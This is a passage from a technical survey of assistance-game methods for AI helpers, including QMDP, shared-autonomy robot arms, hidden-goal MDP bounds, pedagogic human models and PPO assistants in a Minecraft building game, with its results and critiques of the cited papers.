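QMDP does better when the human's ordinary actions reveal the goal, because the assistant then doesn't have to act to gather information. It also avoids some risky actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best policy for that goal. In a gem puzzle where the quickest route to the most likely gem would put another gem out of reach, QMDP kept both reachable, while the sampling assistant was less safe. The sampling assistant did better in the one gem puzzle where CLIPS's inferences about the goal were inaccurate, because it sometimes drew the right goal and helped, while QMDP failed.

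### Sharing control of a robot arm

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) applied QMDP, also called hindsight optimization, to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. The hidden goal is the object the person wants to grasp, and the joystick inputs are the observations. Positions and movements are continuous, so a planner cannot enumerate plans.

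Most earlier systems predicted a single goal and helped only once they were confident of it, but QMDP can start sooner. If the hand is far from two objects that are close together, moving forward has a high value for both, so the arm moves forward even if both are equally likely to be the goal. If the hand is midway between the objects, no movement helps with both, so the arm waits for the person to show a preference.

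The system makes two different assumptions about the user. To infer her goal, it assumes she is approximately Boltzmann-rational and ignores the assistance. To compute the values $Q_\theta$, it assumes she lets go of the joysticks and the robot finishes the job alone. The second assumption is plainly false, but it often gives the values a simple formula and prevents errors in the user model from affecting the values. Javdani and colleagues also update the belief from the joystick inputs only. If the system counted the arm's movement as evidence, moving towards the cup would make it more confident that the user wanted the cup.

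Ten people with robotics experience used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with QMDP and once with a method called blending, which predicts one goal and mixes its own motion with the user's according to its confidence in that prediction. Users were faster with QMDP (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). Their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer QMDP), which leans toward blending, but with ten people this was not statistically significant. One user complained, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

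*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, adds a harder task. Twenty-three people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. The method that waited for a confident prediction helped only 31 per cent of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. QMDP was again faster and needed less user input, and this time users preferred it. In a third task, where a robot and a person wrapped gifts together, QMDP reduced idling and collisions, but the results for total time were mixed.

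These studies compare QMDP only with methods that commit to one goal, not with a planner that values information, so they cannot show how much QMDP loses. Javdani and colleagues argue that the loss is small because users supply inputs all the time. They add that such a planner would move the arm to places where the user's next input was most revealing, and that users would probably find this frustrating. QMDP has a clear advantage in speed. With their simple cost function, the system can choose a new movement 50 times a second.

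### Hidden goals in the worst case

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) had already studied when simple rules are good enough for an assistant, and introduced the hidden-goal MDP. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the full theory with experiments. In a hidden-goal MDP, the human and the assistant take turns, and the human follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and her goal. The assistant's task is to find what this report calls a best response to that policy.

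Fern and colleagues prove that a POMDP is no easier in the worst case when its hidden goal never changes. Deciding whether some assistant policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of rounds is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic outcome. For general POMDPs with deterministic outcomes, the same question is only NP-complete. The difference arises because the human's random choices can stand in for chance events in the environment.

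The proof encodes a logical formula as a game. The formula is a list of clauses, and its variables belong alternately to the human and the assistant. The human's secret goal is one of the clauses. She sets her variables at random, the assistant chooses values for its own, and the pair earns 1 if her clause is true. The assistant can guarantee this reward for every clause only if it can respond to every combination of her values in a way that makes all the clauses true, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

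In this game, the assistant cannot learn from her actions which clause she has until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological. The theorem also does not cover the joint optimum, where the human may choose actions to reveal her goal.

### Help that the human can ignore

Fern and colleagues rule out such cases by defining a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. Every human action has a matching helper action, such as opening the door the human is about to walk through. Before each of her moves, the assistant offers one helper action. If she considers the matching human action good for her goal, she takes it and the pair earns a reward of 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer, does something else that suits her goal, and loses nothing.

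Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete in this model if the environment is random, but a simple rule now has a guarantee. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done, and makes the offer that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. The human would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal, so the rule's regret is the number of offers the human rejects.

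Fern and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rejected offers}] \;\le\; \sum_{\theta} P_0(\theta)\, \log_2 \frac{1}{P_0(\theta)}.$$

This is because every rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the goals that the offer suited held half or more of it, the rejection rules them all out. If they held less than half, only the goals that suit her actual action remain, and these also hold less than half, since the assistant chose the offer that suited the largest share.

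With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3. The first rejection leaves at most four goals, the second at most two, and the third only one. The human therefore rejects at most three offers, however long the task lasts. With a million goals, the limit is 19.

No rule can do much better in every game. Suppose the eight goals are the ends of a path that forks three times. At each fork the assistant has an even chance of opening the wrong door, so any policy averages 1.5 rejections. A wrong prior raises the bound by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that prior is from the true one. An assistant that knows nothing about the prior can treat all goals as equally likely and still have at most log₂ |Θ| rejections.

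The theorem covers this rule but not QMDP, which weights the goals by the full posterior instead of the prior. In a helper-action MDP, QMDP makes the offer that the human is most likely to accept, because an assistant that knew the goal would collect all later rewards whatever it offered now. The same bound on expected rejections holds for QMDP. Let p be the probability that the human accepts. If p is at least 1/2, her response gives the assistant at least 2(1 − p) bits of information on average. If p is below 1/2, any action she takes rules out more than half of the probability, which gives at least one bit. In both cases, the expected gain in bits is at least 1 − p, the expected number of rejections. The total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, so the total expected number of rejections cannot either.

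If the human has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal, the two rules are the same, and Fern and colleagues prove that the result is optimal. The assistant then does not have to sacrifice anything to gain information, because the human's next action is the same whatever the assistant offers.

The bound depends on wrong help being harmless. In the cooking game, an assistant can spoil the sandwich by adding unwanted tomatoes, so no entropy bound applies.

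Fern and colleagues also measured how much a short-sighted rule loses, using a variant of QMDP that assumes the assistant helps once and the human then finishes alone. Twelve students played a game of fetching objects through a grid of doors, and this assistant saved them 55 per cent of their actions. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. In simulations, Fern and colleagues then added a search that looked a few steps ahead and accounted for what the assistant would learn.

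| Simulated task | Short-sighted rule | Three steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Doors: actions saved | 54% | 62% |
| Doors: time per decision | 0.03 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Cooking, eight recipes: actions saved | 64% | 65% |
| Cooking: time per decision | 0.01 seconds | 1.0 seconds |

The search planned with the exact policy that the simulated users followed, an advantage it would not have with real users. Even so, it gained little in the door game and almost nothing in the cooking game.

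### Four levels of reasoning

In all these models the human ignores the assistant's uncertainty. If she takes it into account, she may be able to reveal her goal with her first action, and QMDP's assumption then comes true. Lazarski and Fisac work out when this happens. They use four models of a player, each of which reasons about the one before it:

- H0 is a human who acts as if she were working alone.
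- R1 is an assistant that takes the human for H0 and updates its belief accordingly.
- H2 is a human who expects to be working with R1, and values an action partly for the reply it will bring.
- R3 is an assistant that takes the human for H2.

R1, H2 and R3 all value a pair of actions as QMDP would, by assuming that both players will know the goal from the next round on.

The example is a building task with two possible shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the assistant places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

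Suppose R1 gives the wide shape a prior probability b, and the human places her block at the side. H0 would certainly do this for the wide shape. For the tall shape she could start with either block, so she would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For b = 0.2 this is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. R1 places its own block at the side only if the value is above 0.5, so it places the block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human places her block on top instead, R1 is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it with any move. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the formula already assumes that H0 is perfectly rational.

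H2 escapes this limit because R1 makes occasional mistakes. R1 is Boltzmann-rational, with a parameter that Lazarski and Fisac set to 1 in their plots. With b = 0.2, their formulas give these values for H2:

| Human's block | R1's reply | Value if she wants wide | Value if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | side 34%, top 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | side 88%, top 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape can correctly start with either block, but now has a reason to choose the top one, because R1 is then sure of the goal and errs less often. H2 therefore starts with the top block when she wants the tall shape and the side block when she wants the wide one. R3 knows this, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants the wide shape, whatever its prior, and completes that shape.

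If R1 never made mistakes, this reasoning would fail for b below 1/3, because R1 would build the tall shape after either move and H2 would be indifferent between the moves whichever shape she wanted. Lazarski and Fisac therefore keep R1 slightly fallible while letting the human's rationality, β, go to infinity. As R1 becomes more reliable, β has to grow exponentially faster to keep the signal clear. The signal is weak for less rational humans. With the values in the table, R3's belief in the wide shape after a side block is only 0.31 if H2 has β = 1, and 0.71 if β = 5.

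### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions in the limit of full rationality:

1. H2's best actions for any goal are different from her best actions for every other goal.
2. Each of these actions, followed by the assistant's best reply, earns the full oracle value for its goal.

The first condition lets R3 learn the goal from one action, and the second ensures that sending this signal loses no reward. Their Theorem 1 states that in such a game H2 and R3 are an optimal pair for the whole game, however long it lasts. The proof is that both players know the goal after the first action and can then play as the oracle would, and no pair can earn more than the oracle value. The gap between the joint optimum and the oracle value is therefore zero in this class.

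Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the two conditions and returns the signals in time O(|Θ||A^H||A^R|). With three goals and three actions for each player, that is on the order of 27 steps. This excludes computing the oracle values, which requires solving one MDP per goal beforehand, as QMDP does. If the check fails, the algorithm returns no policy. Lazarski and Fisac leave the case where an action narrows down the goals without identifying one to future work.

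The class is narrow because every goal needs at least one human action of its own, so there can be no more goals than actions. Two-ingredient cooking, with three actions, could qualify with at most three recipes. The building task qualifies only from the position with two blocks in place. It does not qualify at the start because the first block is the same for both shapes. The paper's only test is this example, which has two goals.

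The optimality result also requires a human who reasons like H2. The following averages, for b = 0.2 and an assistant that makes no mistakes of its own, come from the rewards of the building task:

| | R1 assistant | R3 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| H0 human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| H2 human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

R3 does worse than R1 with an H0 human. When she wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, R3 treats this as a signal for the wide shape and places the last block wrongly. Lazarski and Fisac defend R3 because it responds more strongly to the human's actions, so she always has some action that gets her the shape she wants, whatever the assistant believed at first. With R1 she may have no such action. But R3's responsiveness helps her only if she knows or discovers the right action, and the paper reports no tests with human subjects.

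## Planning against a fixed model of the human

R1 and R3 differ only in their model of the human, who acts as if alone in R1's model and teaches in R3's. Once the designer fixes this model, the human's actions can be treated as chance events, and the game becomes an assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this equivalence to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020).

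### The human as part of the environment

Suppose the human follows a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The assistance POMDP then consists of:

- states (s, θ), in which θ is hidden and never changes;
- the assistant's actions $A^R$;
- observations, which are the human's latest action and the new world state;
- the probability of each outcome, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$;
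- the reward $\sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, averaged over what she might do.

A fixed policy can still be complicated. It can include the human's mistakes and habits, and if her actions depend on earlier events, the designer adds those events to the state. It can also describe a person who is still learning what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that helps such a person choose between options. It reports that someone who chooses better alone is not always easier to help, because the assistant may learn less from her choices.

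Fixing the human's policy removes several faults that the approximate planners have in the joint problem. The human's action probabilities no longer depend on the assistant's plan, so pruning is safe even if she is Boltzmann-rational. A point-based backup can again choose the continuation for each observation separately. The error bound for PBVI and the convergence theorem for POMCP hold in their original form. POMCP needs only a program that simulates the human, so it can use a model learned from data. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

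A planner that uses a fixed model of the human ignores how she would behave with a different assistant. Real users do adapt. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) reports that people who steer a robot arm with a joystick change their inputs once the robot shows them what it has inferred. A model fitted to their earlier inputs would be out of date. The paper also finds that a robot can infer the goal more accurately if it takes this change into account.

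### Whether her policy needs the assistant's belief

The human policy above depends only on the state and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues say that some optimal human policy has this form, but they cite a theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the policy can also depend on the assistant's belief. Lazarski and Fisac allow the same dependence.

A small game shows that the belief cannot be dropped in general. In every round, the human either works, which earns 1, or points, which earns nothing. At the same time, the assistant serves one of two dishes and earns 1 if it is the one she wants. The dish she wants is equally likely to be either one and never changes. The assistant sees her actions but not the rewards, and the world state never changes. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 1 in every round is worth 10, so the pair could earn at most 20.

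Suppose she works in every round if she wants dish 1, but points once and then works if she wants dish 2. The assistant's guess in the first round loses 0.5 on average, and the pointing loses another 0.5, so the pair earns 19. A policy that depends only on state and goal has to use the same probabilities in every round, because the state never changes. If she never points, the pair earns 15. If she always points when she wants dish 2, it earns 14.5. Her best policy of this kind is to point with probability 2/9 in each round when she wants dish 2, which earns about 17.2.

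Laidlaw and colleagues' claim is therefore false as a general statement.

### How two best responses can get stuck

Even when the assistant and the human are each responding as well as they can to the other, the result can be far below the joint optimum. Suppose she wants a sandwich with probability 0.6 and soup with probability 0.4. She starts with bread or tomatoes, and choosing tomatoes reduces the reward by 0.1 because she has to fetch them. One time in ten she picks up the wrong ingredient by mistake. The assistant then makes a dish, and the reward is 1 if it is the one she wanted.

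| Human's intention | Assistant always makes a sandwich | Assistant makes soup after tomatoes and a sandwich after bread |
|---|---|---|
| Bread for either dish | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich | 0.56 | 0.86 |

If the human always intends to start with bread, she fetches tomatoes only by mistake. The tomatoes then carry no information about what she wants, so the assistant should always make a sandwich. But if it does, she gains nothing by fetching tomatoes. Neither can improve on 0.59 by changing strategy alone, but they would earn 0.86 if both changed together.

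Collecting more data on how people use this assistant would not reveal the problem. The data would show that people start with bread regardless of what they want, and a planner using that data would again recommend sandwiches.

The loss can be much larger than in this example. With 100 equally likely dishes and 100 signals that carry almost no penalty, a pair stuck in this way makes the right dish 1 per cent of the time, while a pair with a code would almost always make it.

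### Alternating best responses

To improve on a single best response, the designer can alternate, computing the assistant's best response to the human model, then the human's best response to that assistant, and so on. Because the players share one reward, no step can lower the expected reward. With finitely many policies, the process ends at a pair that neither player can improve alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where this works. A human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The assistant sees them and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

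A human who ignores the assistant makes two of whichever item she values more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. The assistant's best response is to make 90 of the kind she made, or 50 of each if she made one of each. Together they earn 69 on average. Given that response, making one of each earns 1 + 50 = 51 in total, while making two of a kind earns 92θ or 92(1 − θ), so she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. This raises the average to 69.27, which is the joint optimum, compared with an oracle value of 69.28.

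Under her first policy, she almost never makes one of each, so the assistant's response to that choice hardly affects the average. If the assistant had responded to it with 90 paperclips, its policy would still have earned 69. She would then have had no reason to change her policy, and the alternation would have stopped there.

### Self-play and private codes

In self-play, a learning algorithm improves both policies together over many simulated games. Random exploration may get the pair out of a trap like the one in the sandwich example, but it isn't guaranteed to.

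Self-play also doesn't reveal which code a real person would use. With six dishes and six signals that don't affect the reward, there are 720 codes that always succeed, and training settles on one more or less by chance. If a person uses a code picked at random from the 720, the assistant makes the right dish one time in six on average, which is no better than guessing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an optimal pair might still help train people to be better teachers. The resulting code is less arbitrary when the alternating best responses start from a human who acts alone. Lazarski and Fisac compare this code to a Schelling focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out, such as noon when they have to meet but haven't agreed on a time. In their building task, a block at the side comes to mean the wide shape because a person building that shape alone would always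 place a block there.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as a best response

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person wants from her behavior, usually assuming that she is pursuing her own goal efficiently and not trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a best response to such a person is to use IRL to update the assistant's belief about what she wants, then act on that belief. They also prove that in some games, including the paperclip game, she should not behave as IRL assumes, even if the assistant always assumes that she does.

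They tested the size of this effect in a simulated navigation task. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while it learns which areas are valuable. The robot then starts from a random position and collects reward alone. An expert who ignores the learning goes straight to the most valuable area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. A teaching human chooses the path τ that maximizes

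$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features of the places on the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot expects from someone with goal θ. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot. The weight η sets how much reward the human gives up to teach.

In one example, the path the human takes to teach the robot visits both valuable areas. Over 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, robots had lower regret when they learned from the teaching human than when they learned from the expert. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to make some mistakes. If it expected random behavior, it learned nothing from her path. If it expected perfect behavior, many goals would have led to the same path, so she could not show the robot which one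 was hers.

Malik and colleagues compared IRL with the joint optimum in the cooking game, using three ingredients and varying the number of recipes. In the IRL version, the human planned as if she were alone, and the assistant solved the resulting POMDP. In the joint optimum, the human taught and the assistant expected to be taught. The IRL pair failed to make the right recipe up to 50 per cent of the time, while the joint solution always made it.

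The difference appears in the game with a sandwich and soup. In both versions, the assistant starts with meat. A human who plans alone may start with meat or bread for either dish, and only tomatoes reveal which dish she wants. After her first action, the assistant's best guess is right two thirds of the time. In the joint solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, so the assistant knows the dish after one round.

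Waiting is a poor move for someone cooking alone, and Malik and colleagues call it pure signaling. Other signals would also work in this kitchen, since bread could signal the sandwich just as well. The pair can even succeed without any signal if the assistant always makes meat and then bread, and the human plans around it. With two recipes, the advantage over IRL can therefore come from the human knowing what the assistant will do, even without teaching.

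### Robustness to human error

Malik and colleagues then varied both the human and the model of her that the assistant used in planning, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Averaged over the assistant's different models, the success rates were:

| Human | Rational | Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | over 90% | over 90% |
| Acts as if alone | about 70% | about 40% |

A follow-up tested ten models of the human. She was rational, Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 or 5, or picked a random action with probability 0.1 or 0.01. Each of these five versions came with and without a bias towards waiting, modeled as a bonus of 0.25 every time she waited. Teaching again led to higher success rates and made errors less harmful.

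These experiments show how valuable it is for the human to teach the assistant, but a designer cannot choose the human. The averages also do not show which assistant is best for a person who acts as if she were alone, because they include assistants that had the wrong model of her.

### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary study to find out whether real people teach. Twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten of them men and ten with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots, one from the joint solution and the other from IRL. They played four games with each robot, with two, three, four and five recipes. Each game had three ingredients and two rounds, and in each round participants saw the robot's move before choosing their own.

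The robot from the joint solution succeeded slightly more often overall, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level (F(1,11) = 3.667, p = 0.08). It was clearly better only with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

The experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that did not, which may have influenced both the ratings and how people played. But many participants said they behaved much the same with both. One described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If that was typical, people taught even the robot that did not expect it. Each person played only one game per robot at each number of recipes, so the result for five recipes rests on 24 games. Malik and colleagues also warn that people may find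 it harder to teach in longer tasks.

### When the human does not teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that assuming a teaching human can backfire. The definition of a best response shows why. If R1 is an exact best response to H0, H2 to R1, and R3 to H2, then

$$J(H0, R3) \;\le\; J(H0, R1) \;\le\; J(H2, R1) \;\le\; J(H2, R3).$$

The first step holds because R1 is the best partner for H0, the second because H2 is the best partner for R1, and the third because R3 is the best partner for H2. Treating a person as a teacher when she is not one gives the lowest of the four values. The opposite mistake is safer because R1 earns at least as much with a teaching human as with the human it plans for.

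In Lazarski and Fisac's building task, R1 earns 1.6 whether or not the human teaches. R3 earns 2.0 with a human who teaches and 1.2 with one who doesn't, so it does better than R1 on average only if more than half of the users teach.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that R3 gives the human more control even if the model of her is wrong. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares average rewards for people with given habits, because their argument is about the results a person could get by changing her habits. Someone who uses the assistant every day may notice that a block at the side always produces the wide shape, and her average can then rise from 1.2 to 2.0. For someone who uses the assistant once, R1 is the safer choice unless she is likely to teach.

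A designer can avoid committing to either model by adding a second hidden variable to the assistance POMDP for whether the human teaches, which doubles the number of hidden states. If the prior over the two types is right, the best response to this mixture earns at least as much on average as R1 or R3. In the building task, the assistant has only one block left to place, so it chooses as R3 would if more than half of users teach and as R1 would otherwise. In a longer task, the assistant could also learn from the human's early actions whether she is teaching.

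## Model-free reinforcement learning in a Minecraft building game

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a neural network on many simulated games, making actions that led to high rewards more likely. A network with a memory can learn to respond to what the human has done without computing a probability for any goal. The planners described so far, by contrast, either list the possible goals or draw samples from a belief about them.

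### Two networks and two goals

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two such networks together. One, the principal, knew the goal and stood in for the human, and the other was the assistant. In most of the experiments, they moved around a 5 × 5 grid that held ten objects of two kinds. The goal was to collect all the objects of one kind, so there were only two possible goals. Both players received a reward of 1 for each correct object, whoever collected it, and −1 for each wrong one. Each game lasted ten steps.

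Each network estimated Q-values for its own five actions from what it had observed during the game. Training ran for 150,000 updates of 100 games each, for a total of 15 million games. Woodward and colleagues then tested ten trained pairs on 100 new layouts. In a second version of the game, each move by the principal reduced the pair's reward by 0.4.

| Assistant | Average reward | Average reward if the principal's moves are penalized |
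|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Trained, with memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Trained, without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| None | 4.0 | 1.2 |

With the penalty, the principal's best strategy was to give a hint and leave the collecting to the assistant, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6. Without the penalty, the assistant with no memory never collected an object. If both kinds are equally common, an object of unknown kind is worth 0 on average, so this assistant had little reason to collect any.

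Ten people later took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with an assistant, while assistants paired with the networks they had trained with averaged 4.6. The assistant inferred the wrong fruit in 12 per cent of the games with people. Excluding those games, the average was 4.7, so the lower average with people came from these errors.

Two networks trained together through self-play can develop a private code that other partners may not understand. In one experiment, the two networks tended to open with a move in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a population of partners.

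### A house whose plan only the human sees

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) to study assistance with many more goals. Minecraft is a video game in which players build things out of cubes. In MBAG, a human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. In each step, a player can wait, move one position, place a block or break one. The game ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps. Both players have unlimited blocks and can see each other's changes to the world.

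Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. Players can place any of ten block types at any of 1,100 positions (11,000 actions), break the block at any position (1,100), and wait or move (7), for a total of 12,107. The count of over 20,000 apparently also includes 11,000 actions for giving a block to the other player, which are useful only in a version of the game where blocks are scarce. Most actions are invalid at any given moment, because players have a limited reach and cannot, for example, break air.

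### What the 10^400 goals are

The house plans come from 2,586 houses that crowd workers built for *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), a Minecraft assistant that follows instructions in chat. The workers were asked to build a house within 30 minutes and given no further guidance. MBAG keeps a gap of one block around each house, so a plan can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses of up to twice that size to fit. They kept separate sets of houses for training and testing, so an assistant is tested on plans it has not seen.

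The number 10^400 therefore counts possible arrangements of blocks, not houses in the data. Laidlaw and colleagues do not derive the figure, but a box of 9 × 8 × 8 has 576 positions, and ten block types can fill them in 10^576 ways. Almost all of these are random jumbles that nobody would build.

The difference matters because how hard it is to infer a goal depends on the probabilities of the goals as well as their number. Identifying one of 10^400 equally likely arrangements takes about 1,329 bits, while identifying one of 2,586 equally likely houses takes about 11. By the entropy bound of Fern and colleagues, an assistant whose wrong offers did no harm could keep them to an average of about 11 for the houses.

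The real task lies between these figures. An assistant can learn what houses have in common, though it cannot pick a test house from a memorized list. If the human has laid three stone blocks in a row at the edge of the site, the wall probably continues in stone. Laidlaw and colleagues mention that digging out the foundation needs hardly any information about the plan, while adding decorations needs a lot.

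### Reward by edit distance

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current world s into the plan θ. According to the text of the paper, a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. The printed formula has the opposite sign. It subtracts the old distance from the new one, so a correct block that reduces the distance from 200 to 199 would earn −1, and the best policy would be to keep the house from being built. The formula that matches the text is

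$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

where s′ is the world after both players have acted.

The paper is also inconsistent about the reward for placing a block where the plan has one of a different type. By edit distance the reward is −1, because someone has to break the block before placing the right one, but an appendix gives it as 0. The data folder names on the code's PyPI page, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, include a reward of −1 for wrong placements, which supports the first reading.

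Without discounting, the rewards over a game add up to the total reduction in distance, so a finished house earns the same amount with or without an assistant. Help raises the return only because discounting gives early rewards more weight and because the game may end before the house is finished. The reward does not include the human's effort. If the assistant places a wrong block and the human breaks it, the two rewards cancel, apart from the discount on the second.

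Laidlaw and colleagues report the percentage of the house completed, the number of place and break actions the human took, and the percentage of the house that the assistant built. The last measure can be negative if the assistant does more damage than useful building. A good assistant reduces the number of actions the human takes without reducing the percentage of the house completed.

### Proximal policy optimization

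Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP, and trained an assistant for it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy and estimates an advantage A for each action, meaning how much better the result was than the network had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep one noisy batch from changing the policy too much, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the objective

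$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

averaged over the actions in the batch. Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Laidlaw and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If an action with a probability of 10 per cent turned out well, raising its probability to 12 per cent improves the objective, but raising it further does not.

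PPO can learn the building itself well. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained it to build alone from a visible plan, it completed 96 per cent of the house within five minutes on average. With the plan hidden, it had to learn to help a simulated human that imitates recorded players. The table gives averages for this task over 1,000 games with test houses. Each PPO row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

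| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward for its own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

The first PPO assistant did not help the human, while the last one saved her nine actions. Working alone, the human completes 70.8 per cent of a house in 200 actions, so a whole house takes at most about 280 correct actions, and the 7.2 per cent contributed by the assistant amounts to about 20 blocks.

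An appendix lists 21 variants of PPO, only two of which built more than 1 per cent of the house. The worst made a net contribution of −14.4 per cent and reduced the share of the house completed to 62.4 per cent, well below what the simulated human achieves alone.

Small differences between these variants may be due to chance. The variant without memory that receives reward only for its own actions built 3.5 per cent in the main results, but a variant with the same description built 0.0 per cent in the appendix. The stated margins of error for these two figures are at most 0.7 points, which is too small to explain that gap. These margins probably reflect variation between test games, not between training runs.

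### Why PPO learned to do so little

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noise in the reward. Both players share the reward, so the assistant also receives credit for what the human does, which it can barely influence. To estimate this effect roughly, suppose the human's 200 actions are all correct and fall at random over 1,500 steps. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, her contribution to the return from any step onward averages 2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A correct block from the assistant adds at most 1, so random variation in her behavior can easily hide it.

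The second part of their explanation concerns the start of training, when the assistant acts almost at random. Even at a position that belongs to the house, a random choice among the nine solid block types is right only one time in nine and loses 0.78 on average, whereas doing nothing loses nothing. The clearest early lesson is therefore to leave the blocks alone, and an assistant that stops building no longer gathers the experience it needs to learn when building is worthwhile. Even a trained assistant gains from placing a block only if it is right more than half the time. *MindZero* (2026) describes a similar dilemma in a smaller building task, where helping with the wrong goal can incur large penalties but waiting limits how much the assistant can help.

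Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO struggles because it has to use this one noisy signal to learn both how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction.

Their variants support the first two parts better than the third. To reduce the noise, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. To counter the early punishment, they added a "block-placing loss", a training signal that compares the type of each block the assistant places with the type the plan has in that position. This signal fades out over the first two million steps. In the appendix, each of these changes achieved almost nothing without the other:

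| PPO without memory | Shared reward | Reward for own actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Without block-placing loss | 2.2% | 0.0% (3.5% in the main results) |
| With block-placing loss | 0.3% | 7.2% |

To test the third part, they also trained the network to predict the plan, using a separate output with its own training signal. This should have helped if learning to predict were the main obstacle, but it reduced the share built by the best variant from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. Among the five pairs of variants that differ only in this signal, adding it made the assistant worse in three and better in two, with each improvement smaller than one percentage point.

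This does not refute the explanation, because PPO never used the predictions to choose an action. The part of the network that chose actions shared only its lower layers with the prediction output, and it still had to learn from the noisy reward. AssistanceZero, the method that succeeded in MBAG, uses its predictions to plan.

The result for memory is surprising, since an assistant has to draw conclusions from the human's past actions. Part of the reason may be that many of those actions are visible in the current state of the world. For every position, the network receives the current block and which player last changed it, so a network without memory can still see which walls the human has started.

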